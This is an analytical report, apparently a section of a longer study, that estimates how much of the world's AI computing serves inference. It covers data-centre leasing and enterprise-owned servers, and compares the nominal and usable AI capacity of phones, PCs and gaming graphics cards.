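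OpenAI's token count excludes ChatGPT, and none of the three counts covers Anthropic's own service or most of the recommendation systems at Google and Meta. These omissions probably explain only part of the gap between the two methods. The formula also counts only arithmetic, while chips serving users often wait for memory or for the next request. Modest changes to the formula's inputs would match the budget evidence for Google. If DeepMind used 600,000 H100e for inference at the end of 2025, Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens would fit an average utilisation of about 4%, or a model with about 120 billion active parameters.

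Some work needs little arithmetic. According to Sacra, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data for Anthropic. Under the assumptions above, this took the arithmetic capacity of 1.4 H100s. Two H100s have only 160 GB of memory, too little to hold a very large model, let alone 950 conversations. The agents could run on so little capacity only if they shared a much larger group of chips with other users.

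Anthropic publishes no comparable total, and its revenue is a poor substitute. Usage fees made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests about $13.4 billion in usage fees in the third quarter. Its prices ranged from $2 per million input tokens on Sonnet 5.5 to $50 per million output tokens on Fable 5.1. Those fees would correspond to about 90 trillion tokens a month if every token were priced at the $50 rate, or 2.2 quadrillion at the $2 rate. Discounts could raise the number further. Strauss and O'Reilly want developers to report token volumes using a common definition, because the same text can produce different counts at different companies.

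### Input tokens, output tokens and energy per query

Token totals usually combine input, the text given to a model, with output, the text it generates. Both need about the same arithmetic per token, but memory speed limits output more. Anthropic's prices reflect this difference. It charges five times as much for output as for input on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to cost.

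Suppose chips reach 40% utilisation on input tokens and 8% on output tokens. Processing a quadrillion tokens a month would then take 146,000 H100e if half were input, but only 68,000 if 90% were. Coding agents tend towards the second case because they read far more text than they write. They also read the same text repeatedly, and operators save the intermediate results so that chips don't have to reprocess it. A company that counts those repeated tokens can report a much larger total with little extra computing.

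Estimates based on energy per query have similar problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day by the middle of that year, which comes to 850 megawatt-hours a day, or an average of 35 MW. OpenAI had roughly 1 GW of capacity at the time, so ChatGPT's queries would have used only about 3.5% of it.

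That is far below any of the budget estimates. Altman did not explain how OpenAI calculated the figure, and it may leave out idle servers. The calculation also excludes the API. A figure for an average query in mid-2025 is a poor guide to 2026, when a single request can start an agent that works for hours. Energy per query is useful for estimating a particular product's footprint, but much less useful for estimating how many chips its operator sets aside.

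### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between inference and training much less clear. A model generates many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A grading program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the first model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is the same computation as answering a user, and only the parameter adjustment is training in the narrower sense.

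Developers count the computing used to generate text during model training as research and development, so their budgets understate how many chips run inference. No leading developer publishes the amount. If reinforcement learning took half of a company's research computing, and generating text took 80% of that, then 40% of its research chips would be generating text. A company that budgeted half its computing for inference and half for research would then have 70% of its chips doing some kind of inference.

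The computing used for reinforcement learning has also been growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain this growth for only another year or two before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. If they kept up that pace, reinforcement learning should by now take a large part of their research computing.

Developers' own use of their models is another borderline case. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write training code, the chips are running a finished model for a user, but the purpose is research. These chips would need to be counted under a rule meant to detect AI systems doing AI research, but not under a rule about services to the public. An inspector who could see only what the chips were computing would have trouble telling either borderline case from ordinary customer traffic.

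It therefore makes sense to separate the share of capacity that serves users from the share that generates text for any purpose. Budgets measure the first, and the range at the end of this section refers to it. The second is higher, perhaps by 10 to 20 percentage points at developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Why the share keeps changing

Demand for inference varies over the day, while the number of chips stays the same. A company that needs half of its chips for users at the busiest hour may need only a quarter at night. If it gives the freed chips to research, its inference share falls from 50% to 25% and rises again the next morning. If it leaves them idle, half of its chips are still budgeted for inference.

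Companies have good reasons to keep their chips busy when demand is low. Anthropic charges less for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, which lets it choose when to run that work. Forlini reported that Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns work to different types of chip across its cloud suppliers. This software makes the share of capacity that runs inference easier to change and harder for an outsider to estimate from the hardware.

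The share of capacity that runs inference changes over months with model releases and sales. A company needs chips for the last big training runs before a release, then to serve customers afterward. Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, so it can't quickly add cheap capacity when demand jumps. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 144% while its computing costs grew 64%. Unless serving customers became much cheaper, inference must have taken a larger share of its computing.

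Utilisation also differs between inference and training, and many published shares confuse capacity with busy hours. Suppose a company assigns half of its chips to inference and half to training, and they are busy 20% and 80% of the time respectively, the rates Berkeley Lab assumes for 2030. Inference then has 50% of the capacity but only 20% of the busy hours. Both figures are correct, but the 50% share is the relevant one for estimating inference capacity, because the idle chips are available to serve users.

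### A range for the world

The most widely quoted worldwide figures put inference at about two-thirds of AI computing. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that share for 2026, and Berkeley Lab's electricity model uses 65% for 2024, based on information from Omdia. Nobody collects the split from operators worldwide, so such figures have to be forecasts or analysts' assumptions.

The table uses the budget evidence for a rough test on the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. For DeepMind, it subtracts the two estimates of research computing from the total of 1.6 million. The shares for Meta's laboratory and SpaceX are guesses that assume both did much more research than serving. The share for everyone else is also an assumption.

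| User | H100e running | Inference share | H100e for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 25–50% | 0.4–0.9 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 30–40% | 0.4–0.5 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 13–37% | 0.2–0.6 million |
| Meta's laboratory and SpaceX | 1.6 million | 10–30% | 0.2–0.5 million |
| Everyone else | 9.9 million | 40–80% | 4.0–7.9 million |
| World | 16 million | 32–65% | 5.1–10.4 million |

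Most of the uncertainty comes from the last group, which has over 60% of the chips and almost no published budgets. It includes about 1.6 million H100e that Google and Meta used for recommendation and other internal work, much of it inference. It also includes companies that run openly available models and do mostly inference. Others in the group do less inference, including smaller developers like Z.ai, which spent almost everything on research, as well as scientific users and cloud customers who train their own models.

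For inference to have used two-thirds of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, everyone other than the leading developers would have needed to use at least 83% of their chips for it, even if every leading developer was at the top of its range. That is possible but looks high. The required share rises as the leading developers use more of the world's chips. If they used half of the running chips, with 40% of those on inference, everyone else would need to use 93% of theirs for inference.

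Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be growing faster than the rest. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Their inference shares for 2026 appear to be around a third or less, so Deloitte's two-thirds is hard to support if it means chips that serve users. It would be easier to defend if it also included chips that generate text during reinforcement learning.

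A defensible estimate is that one-third to two-thirds of running capacity serves users. The evidence doesn't strongly favour half, the convenient middle value, over 40% or 60%. With 26 to 33 million H100e running in September 2026, inference capacity would be about 9 to 22 million H100e.

Better disclosure by a few companies would narrow the range. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing, and says that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor this. Similar figures from OpenAI, Google and Meta would resolve most of the uncertainty about the five developers, but much less of the uncertainty about the thousands of other users, whose chips account for most of the range's width.

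## Colocation hosts and company-owned servers

Many of the least documented AI chips belong to companies outside the AI industry, or sit in data centres whose landlords own none of the equipment. Landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty know how many megawatts they have leased, but not necessarily how many chips that power supplies. A bank or carmaker that buys its own AI servers rarely has a reason to publish how many it has. Analysts therefore rely on market research firms, which track buildings and server sales, and on surveys of data centre operators.

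### Why hosts and owners overlap

The broadest breakdown comes from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. Synergy analyses the sites of the largest cloud and internet companies, tracks more than 320 colocation companies, and estimates capacity on other companies' premises from hardware sales. Its figures cover all computing, not only AI. The 2018 shares come from CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*, which uses Synergy's data.

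| Where the computers are | 2018 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own buildings | 12% | about 28% |
| Buildings that hyperscalers lease | 10% | about 20% |
| Other colocation | 22% | 20% |
| Companies' own premises | 56% | 32% |

At the end of 2025, landlords' buildings held about 40% of the world's capacity, hyperscalers operated 48%, and companies' own premises held 32%. These shares add up to about 120% because the first two both include the space that hyperscalers lease from landlords.

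DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026) puts the leased share at about 34% of the capacity that ten large companies were using at the end of 2025, a little lower than the just over 40% implied by Synergy's figures. The two firms track different sets of companies, and DC Byte's ten include CoreWeave, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The leased share varies far more between companies than between the two averages: about 40% for Microsoft, 30% for Amazon's cloud business, 20% for Google, 12% for Meta, and close to 100% for Oracle and CoreWeave.

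Leasing is growing, but not fast enough to displace hyperscalers' own buildings soon. DC Byte found that colocation makes up 44% of the capacity these companies have committed to or are building, and that this colocation pipeline is about twice the size of what they already lease. If the capacity in use today is 100 units, 34 of them leased, the pipeline has 68 leased units and about 155 units in total. Finishing all of it would raise the leased share to only 40%:

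(34 + 68) ÷ (100 + 155) = 40%

No one publishes the leased share for AI chips alone. The table below applies DC Byte's shares to the chip ownership estimates for the end of 2025, which assumes that companies split AI chips between leased and owned data centers in the same proportions as their other computers. Microsoft's and Oracle's chip totals are approximate, and Amazon and Meta share a row because the published figures don't separate them cleanly.

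| Owner | H100e owned | Leased share | H100e in leased buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 20% | 1.0 million |
| Microsoft | 3.0 million | 40% | 1.2 million |
| Amazon and Meta | 5.3 million | 12–30% | 0.6–1.6 million |
| Oracle | 0.9 million | about 100% | 0.9 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | about 100% | 0.85 million |
| Total | 15 million | 30–37% | 4.6–5.5 million |

On this estimate, about a quarter of the world's 20 million H100e belonged to these six companies but were housed in buildings owned by others. The true share could be higher, because AI capacity is newer than other data center capacity and newer capacity is more often leased. It could also be lower, because some of the largest AI sites, such as Amazon's campus in Indiana, belong to the company that owns the chips. Smaller neoclouds and enterprises also rent space, so landlords host more AI chips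 than the table includes.

### Oracle's leased sites

Oracle owns about as many AI chips as CoreWeave, but other companies own almost all the buildings that house them, including those at Abilene. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis found that Oracle signed leases for more than 2 GW of US data centre capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company.

Oracle's capital spending was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half of Meta's. Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending goes on computing equipment because it leases its sites, whereas Meta's also has to cover land and buildings. This is one reason Epoch AI raised its estimate of Oracle's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue to 7–8%, from the roughly 6% that a simple comparison of capital spending would give.

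Lease totals are a poor substitute for chip counts. At Abilene's efficiency, 2 GW of IT power would hold about 2.5 million H100e, well over twice what Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Oracle had signed leases for buildings that developers had not finished and where it had not yet installed all its chips.

Landlords' investment figures exclude the chips that tenants install. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), the property firm JLL expects about 100 GW of new data centre capacity between 2026 and 2030, worth $1.2 trillion as property. It expects tenants to spend another $1 trillion to $2 trillion on IT equipment, so the landlords' share would be between 38% and 55% of the total. JLL also puts occupancy at 97% worldwide, but a tenant can lease a hall long before installing anything in it.

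### What companies buy for their own use

IDC tracks spending on AI servers and storage. Its *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) reports that cloud and shared environments took 84.1% of the $82.0 billion spent in the second quarter of 2025. The other $13.0 billion went to equipment that one organisation keeps for itself. Fernandez (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*, reports that the cloud and shared portion was over 86% of $86 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $12 billion at most. Spending outside the cloud was therefore flat or falling while the total grew.

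These are the latest public figures for the split between cloud and other settings. IDC's summaries for the next two quarters give totals of $89.9 billion and $89.7 billion but don't divide them this way.

IDC also attributed 86.7% of the spending in the second quarter of 2025 to hyperscalers, cloud companies and digital service providers. Everyone else, including enterprises, governments and universities, spent the remaining 13.3%, or $10.9 billion.

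That 13.3% probably overstates these buyers' share of AI chips, because IDC defines AI infrastructure by what a server runs. It includes servers for traditional applications "with some AI functionality", so a company's database server could count even if it has no AI chip. Servers without accelerators made up $6.6 billion of the quarter's total. The share of accelerated servers that went to enterprises, governments and universities depends on how much of that $6.6 billion they bought:

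- **In proportion to their overall spending:** about 13% of accelerated servers.
- **Half of it:** ($10.9 billion − $3.3 billion) ÷ $73.8 billion, or about 10%.
- **All of it:** ($10.9 billion − $6.6 billion) ÷ $73.8 billion, or about 6%.

The last case is too extreme, because hyperscalers also buy such servers. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) describes hyperscalers running inference on ordinary processors to save money.

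### What server makers report

Enterprises usually buy from branded server makers such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), while hyperscalers often buy directly from contract manufacturers. The branded makers publish AI revenue totals that combine sales to enterprises with sales to much larger customers. If they reported enterprise sales separately, analysts could estimate enterprise capacity much as they estimate Nvidia's shipments.

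In November 2026, Dell reported quarterly AI server revenue of $22.0 billion, up 291% from a year earlier (Dell, 2026). That is about a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue for nearly the same quarter, so even a rough breakdown of Dell's sales by customer type would be valuable. A year earlier, Dell had described its pipeline of possible orders only as a mix of "neocloud, sovereign and enterprise customers".

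Dell says that more than 7,500 customers are deploying its "AI Factories", its name for packages of AI equipment. This is evidence that many organisations own some AI hardware, but not that they own much. If 7,000 of them each had one server with eight B300s, they would have 140,000 H100e between them, about a seventh as much as the Abilene campus. Dell's backlog of $132.3 billion suggests that some of the other customers are very large. The company also says it checks whether buyers have access to capital, land and power, which would probably be unnecessary for a single server.

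Market shares can't fill the gap either. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) covers sales of all servers in the second quarter of 2026. Contract manufacturers selling directly to customers had 53.9% of revenue, down from 60.6% a year earlier. Dell had 13.4% and HPE 3.5%.

Enterprises, neoclouds and government-backed projects all buy from branded makers, so the shift towards those makers may not come from enterprises alone. Stolarski and colleagues say demand is broadening to all three groups, and describe enterprises as only "beginning" to adopt AI agents and inference.

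### Surveys of where companies run inference

Surveys give a very different impression of how much inference companies run themselves. In Uptime Institute's *AI Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025), 32% of 340 data centre operators said they hosted applications that perform inference, and another 45% planned to. Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, then asked where they ran the greatest part of it:

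| Main location for inference | Share of 103 respondents |
|---|---|
| On-premises, in a central data centre | 46% |
| Colocation | 34% |
| Public cloud | 14% |
| On-premises, at smaller local sites | 3% |
| Laptops, phones and other user devices | 2% |

With 103 respondents, the 46% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if the sample was random. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. Uptime Institute surveyed people who own or operate data centres, so companies that rent all their computing from the cloud probably did not take part. Almost a quarter of the wider sample worked for colocation providers, and some of them may have been describing their own buildings.

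Even a perfect sample of companies would be a poor guide to computing capacity, because each company counts once, whatever its size. Suppose 100 companies run inference, and 46 of them each use a single local server with eight H100s. Those servers total 368 H100e. If one of the other companies rents 10,000 H100s from a cloud provider, the local servers provide less than 4% of the capacity, although 46% of the companies rely on them.

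Questions about whether a company runs any AI locally are even less informative. Cisco's *The AI Infrastructure Report* (2026) found that 96% of organisations run AI across a mix of cloud, on-premises and local equipment. That figure would include a company with one small server and a huge cloud contract, as well as one with many servers and a small cloud contract. Cisco also sells equipment for such mixed systems.

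Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in Uptime Institute's annual *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that enterprises ran 46% of their IT workloads in third-party facilities and 44% in their own data centres, based on 295 responses. They caution that these shares do not measure the scale of the work, for example in megawatts. Uptime Institute has also run a newer AI survey, with 1,141 respondents, but sells the detailed inference results to subscribers.

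The annual survey's questions on power are more useful, because the answers show what existing buildings can hold. A server with eight H100s needs about 10 kW, while the most common rack in the survey used 4 to 5 kW. Only 24% of 676 respondents had any rack at 30 kW or above. A rack of 72 B200s needs about 130 kW, so most of these data centres could not house one without new power and cooling equipment. They could still hold smaller AI servers if operators spread them out.

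In the 2025 survey, 68% of 63 respondents who ran inference on their own premises named privacy or security as a main reason. Some companies will therefore probably keep their own capacity even where renting is cheaper, but the survey doesn't show how much.

### Government-backed projects

"Sovereign AI" projects backed by governments outside the United States accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, or roughly $29 billion. If 84% of that money went on computing and the rest on networking, it would have bought 0.9 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 1.7 million if they were all B200s.

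Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these chips. A French neocloud that has state support and rents its space could therefore be counted in Nvidia's sovereign revenue, in estimates of neocloud capacity and in its landlord's leased megawatts.

Nvidia also seems to use the term broadly. IDC's regional shares imply that organisations outside the United States and China accounted for 12–14% of AI infrastructure spending in 2025, or about $40 billion of the $318 billion total. Nvidia's sovereign revenue would equal about 70% of that. Either governments were involved in most AI infrastructure outside those two countries, or Nvidia applies the label to projects with only light government involvement. IDC may also assign some purchases to different countries than Nvidia does.

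The much-publicized Gulf projects were a small part of the total. Spending in the Middle East and Africa reached $1.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up more than sixfold in a year but only 2% of the world total, according to IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026). Regional spending fell to $1.1 billion the next quarter. IDC attributes the region's growth to a few large government-backed deals, so one delayed order can change the regional figure a lot.

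### A range for company-owned capacity

Two rough calculations put bounds on the share of AI computing that enterprises own. The first uses IDC's spending data, in which buyers other than cloud and internet companies accounted for about 6–13% of accelerated server spending. These buyers had no TPUs or Trainium chips, which provided about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Applying the 6–13% to the other three-quarters gives enterprises about 5–10% of all AI computing.

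The second calculation starts from the 3.4 million H100e in Epoch AI's "Other" group and subtracts neocloud capacity and chips smuggled to China. Neoclouds working with Nvidia had about 3 GW installed at the end of 2025, presumably including CoreWeave's 0.85 GW. If the roughly 2.15 GW outside CoreWeave was IT power and provided 890 H100e per megawatt, as OpenAI's fleet did, it held about 1.9 million H100e. Subtracting that and the low smuggling estimate of 0.3 million leaves 1.2 million H100e, or 6% of the world total. If the 3 GW was facility power, about 10% is left. If smuggling was near the top of its range, almost nothing is left.

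Both results include universities and national laboratories, so enterprises alone must own less. A reasonable range for enterprises is 3–8% of the installed stock at the end of 2025, or 0.6 to 1.6 million H100e. The evidence for this range is weak, especially for the lower end, which is mostly a judgement that thousands of customers with at least a few servers each must together own a non-negligible amount. Tesla, the best-documented example, had 120,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the world total.

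If enterprises have kept the same share since then, they would own about 1.3 to 3.4 million of the roughly 42 million H100e sold by September 2026. Their share of inference capacity may be somewhat higher than their share of chips, because few of them train large models.

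## Phones, personal computers and gaming graphics cards

The world totals so far leave out the processors in people's own devices. Epoch AI excludes gaming cards and self-driving car chips from its Nvidia count, and the data centre trackers don't cover consumer hardware. There are so many of these devices that their combined rated speed is similar to that of all the AI chips in data centres. Far less of that speed is usable for AI, and people seem to use only a tiny part of it.

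Analysts estimate device capacity from shipments over several years, less the devices that owners have retired:

device capacity in H100e = devices still in use × operations per second per device ÷ 1,979 trillion

For example, 100 million laptops that each have a rating of 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second (40 TOPS) come to:

100 million × 40 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion = 2.0 million H100e

On paper, that is more computing than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

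### Counting the devices

An "AI PC" is a computer with a neural processing unit (NPU), a built-in processor for AI arithmetic. The research firm Gartner (2025) projected shipments of 77.8 million AI PCs in 2025, or 31% of the market, and 143 million in 2026. AI PCs made up 15.6% of sales in 2024, which is about 39 million if the market was the same size as in 2025. Shipments over the three years total about 260 million, and most of these computers should still be in use.

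The 2026 figure is a forecast, and such forecasts can be far off. A year earlier, Gartner (2024) forecast that AI PCs would make up 43% of the market in 2025. Definitions also vary. Counterpoint Research's *AI-Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026* gives about 59% for "AI-advanced" PCs alone, more than Gartner's 55% for all AI PCs.

Phones are more numerous. Manufacturers had shipped 500 million phones capable of generative AI by the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million*. Counterpoint's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) puts their share at 36% of shipments in 2025 and 45% of 1.08 billion in 2026. These figures imply cumulative shipments of about 1.1 billion by the end of 2026. Few owners will have retired theirs, because the first such phones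 appeared in late 2023 and, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*, people now keep a phone for nearly four years.

Most phones in use are older or cheaper models that cannot run generative AI. My Mobile India reports that Apple and Samsung each have more than a billion active devices and together account for 44% of the installed base, which implies at least 4.5 billion active smartphones worldwide. About a quarter of these can run generative AI.

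For graphics cards, the main source is the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research. Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million cards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, and about 47 million over the four quarters to June. Sales used to be lower, at 18.2 million in the first half of 2024, as TechPowerUp reported. If cards last four years and earlier sales ran at that rate, about 155 million are in use:

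47 million + (3 × 36 million) = 155 million

The firm's own forecasts of the installed base are similar, but they change a lot. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, forecast 152 million cards for 2029. A quarter later, the forecast for the same year was 172 million, according to I-Connect007, a trade publication. A count of every graphics processor would be far larger, because most PCs have a weak one built in. Peddie, in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, forecast an installed base of almost 3 billion for this wider category.

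Converting these counts to H100e requires an average rating for each kind of device. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists about 35 TOPS for an iPhone 16 Pro and 45 for a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, so 40 is a reasonable figure for phones, though it is high for older AI PCs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, or 0.33 H100e each. Cheaper cards are much slower. An RTX 4050 laptop chip has less than a sixth as many of the relevant processing units as an RTX 4090, which suggests about 0.05 H100e. The table assumes an average of 0.1 H100e for gaming cards.

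| Device | Number, about the end of 2026 | Assumed H100e each | Theoretical H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-capable phones | 1.1 billion | 0.02 | 22 million |
| AI PCs | 260 million | 0.02 | 5 million |
| Graphics cards | 155 million | 0.1 | 16 million |
| Total | | | 43 million |

The total is about the same as the 42 million H100e that sellers had delivered to data centres by September 2026. The average rating for graphics cards is a guess, so their row could easily be off by a factor of two.

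### Correcting the laptop example

The theoretical figure assumes that a device can use all of its arithmetic speed. Suppose each of the 100 million laptops runs a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. The model takes up 4 GB, so it fits on most recent laptops. Each token needs about 16 billion operations, so at its rated speed a laptop would generate 2,500 tokens per second.

Memory speed makes this impossible, because the laptop has to read all 4 GB for each new token. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) lists a memory speed of 102.4 GB per second for an Apple M2 laptop. At that speed, the laptop can generate at most 26 tokens per second, which uses only 1% of the 40 TOPS.

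Real software doesn't reach the memory limit either. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, an iPhone and a laptop graphics chip each reached about half of it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Heat slows devices further when they run continuously. A guess for laptops, many of which have fans, is a 20% loss of speed.

| Correction | Assumption | Tokens per second per laptop |
|---|---|---|
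| None | Full use of 40 TOPS | 2,500 |
| Memory speed | 102.4 GB per second | 26 |
| Software | Half of the memory limit | 13 |
| Heat | 20% loss | 10 |

A measured result supports the last row. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that an Apple M2 Pro laptop generated 15 tokens per second with an 11-billion-parameter model. Adjusting for the laptop's slower memory and smaller model gives about 10.5 tokens per second, if the precision was similar.

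An H100 also falls short of its rated speed, but by much less. At 10% of its peak, the utilisation assumed earlier for token counts, it generates about 12,400 tokens per second with the same model. It would therefore take about 1,200 laptops to match one busy H100:

100 million × 10 ÷ 12,400 = 81,000 H100e

The adjustments so far cut the laptops' nominal capacity of 2.0 million H100e by 96%, to about 80,000, before allowing for the hours when they are off. If they are on for eight hours a day, 27,000 H100e are available on average. If one owner in five used a laptop to generate text for ten minutes a day, the work would keep only about 110 H100s busy. A data centre would need about 560 H100s to handle the same work at peak demand if its chips were busy 20% of the time. The hours and the number of users are illustrative, since no one has measured them across a large population.

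These corrections apply to writing text. Devices, like data centre chips, use more of their rated speed when reading a prompt. The iPhone in the tests read its prompt at about 607 tokens per second but wrote at 26. A laptop that writes short summaries of long documents therefore delivers more of its theoretical capacity than the example suggests.

### Why sharing a chip matters so much

Most of the H100's advantage comes from serving many people at once. With a single user and the model stored at 8 bits, its memory speed would limit it to about 420 tokens per second, which is 42 times the laptop's speed instead of 1,200 times. A data centre can process many customers' requests in each pass through the model, but a personal device normally has only one user.

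Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured the effect on an Nvidia B200. With an 8-billion-parameter model, processing 64 queries together cut the energy per query from 6,449 to 548 joules, while the chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts. Dividing power by energy per query gives the rate at which it answered them:

255 ÷ 6,449 = 0.04 queries per second

883 ÷ 548 = 1.6 queries per second

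The chip therefore processed about 40 times as many queries while using 3.5 times the power. A laptop could in principle combine requests from several of its own apps, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not test this.

### Heat and batteries

Phones have no fans, so they can run at top speed only briefly. Tummalapalli and colleagues had each device write the same kind of long essay 20 times, with one-second pauses. The iPhone 16 Pro started at up to 40 tokens per second and ended at about 24, a loss of 41.5%. The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, to about 10 tokens per second, but the team had turned its screen off and limited its settings to keep it cool.

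Phones also slow down from heat when training a model. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), training speed on a plugged-in phone fell from 166 tokens per second to between 83 and 89. Half of that drop came in the first six minutes, and speed recovered within minutes of stopping. Heat therefore slows a phone considerably if it runs an agent all day, but hardly at all if it only answers an occasional question.

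The iPhone used 5% of its battery on the 20 essays, so a full charge would last about 400 essays. The laptop with an RTX 4050 used 12% in about five and a half minutes. At that rate its battery would last roughly 45 minutes, well below the two to three hours that Tummalapalli and colleagues estimate.

### Gaming cards and high-memory desktops

A good gaming card or a desktop with a lot of memory is closer to a small server than to a phone. The speeds below are for one user at a time.

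| Device | Parameters in the model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a 40-TOPS NPU | 1.5 billion | 7 |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra, warm | 1.5 billion | 10 |
| iPhone 16 Pro, hot | 1.5 billion | 24 |
| RTX 4050 laptop, on battery | 1.5 billion | 132 |
| Apple M3 Ultra desktop | 1.5 billion | 155 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1.5 billion | 265 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 8 billion | 151 |

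An NPU's rating can be a poor guide to its speed. The NPU in the first row has about the same rating as a phone's, but it was the slowest device in the table because its memory is slow.

Memory size limits even the best gaming cards. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, and a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes up 35 GB. Javat and Kazakov found that owners can shrink the model to 2 or 3 bits per parameter, which makes its answers worse, or keep part of it in the computer's main memory, which makes it more than 90% slower. Owners of Apple's desktops can avoid this choice because the graphics processor can use all of the machine's memory, up to 512 GB. An Apple desktop with 96 GB had room for an 80-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Apple shipped 6.7 million computers of all kinds in the last quarter of 2025, according to Gartner (2026), but shipment totals don't show how many have that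 much memory.

Gaming cards can also serve several users at once. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small businesses, one RTX 5090 generated about 889 tokens per second for 16 simultaneous requests and 1,683 for 64. The second figure is 11 times the card's single-user speed in the table, although the two measurements may use different AI models. AI chip counts omit the inference capacity of a company with a few of these cards.

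These cards are also cheap for their theoretical capacity. An RTX 5090 provides about 0.44 H100e, estimated by scaling from the RTX 4090 by the number of processing units. It cost under $2,500 in 2025, or less than $6,000 per H100e, compared with about $28,000 for an H100. This helps explain why gaming cards account for so much theoretical capacity but so little revenue. Nvidia's revenue from outside data centres, including gaming cards, was about $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 7% of its total, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026).

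The wide availability of gaming graphics cards makes small clusters hard to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a rule covering tens of AI chips would also require checking that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards.

### What local models can do

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on about a million single-turn chat and reasoning queries. For 88.7% of the queries, at least one of the models answered successfully, but reaching that rate in practice would require always picking the right model for each query. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3% successfully, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. A chat answer counted as successful if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from a much larger open model.

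The term "local" covers devices with very different capabilities. GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters in total, ran on an Apple desktop with 128 GB of memory, whereas a phone may have only 8 GB. On a smaller set of queries, an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-parameter model answered 38% correctly and took 37 seconds per query. An Apple M4 Max desktop running the same model answered 44.5% correctly and took 3.5 seconds per query.

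High-memory desktops can also run agents, but slowly. On 80 command-line tasks, a model running on the M4 Max solved 37.5% and took 11 times as long as the same model on a server with eight H100s, which solved 39.7%.

Using benchmark data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming card could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that local models are keeping up. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that open models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, though most of the strongest open models are too large for a gaming card. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a future model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open model, would fit on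 one RTX 5090 by late 2027.

### How much AI people run on their devices

There is much less evidence on actual use. Counterpoint Research sees "a clear gap" between phones that can run generative AI and phones whose owners regularly use it. Owning such a phone is also weak evidence of where the computing happens, since some of its AI features depend on the cloud.

Web browsers provide one of the few measurements of local AI use. *On-device model inference in 2026* (2026) reports that in August about 84% of browsers supported WebGPU, which lets websites use the device's graphics processor, but only about 0.004% of page loads in Chrome used it. That share had grown sevenfold in a year. The figure includes games and other graphics as well as AI, and it misses apps that run outside the browser, so it is a weak guide to local AI use in general.

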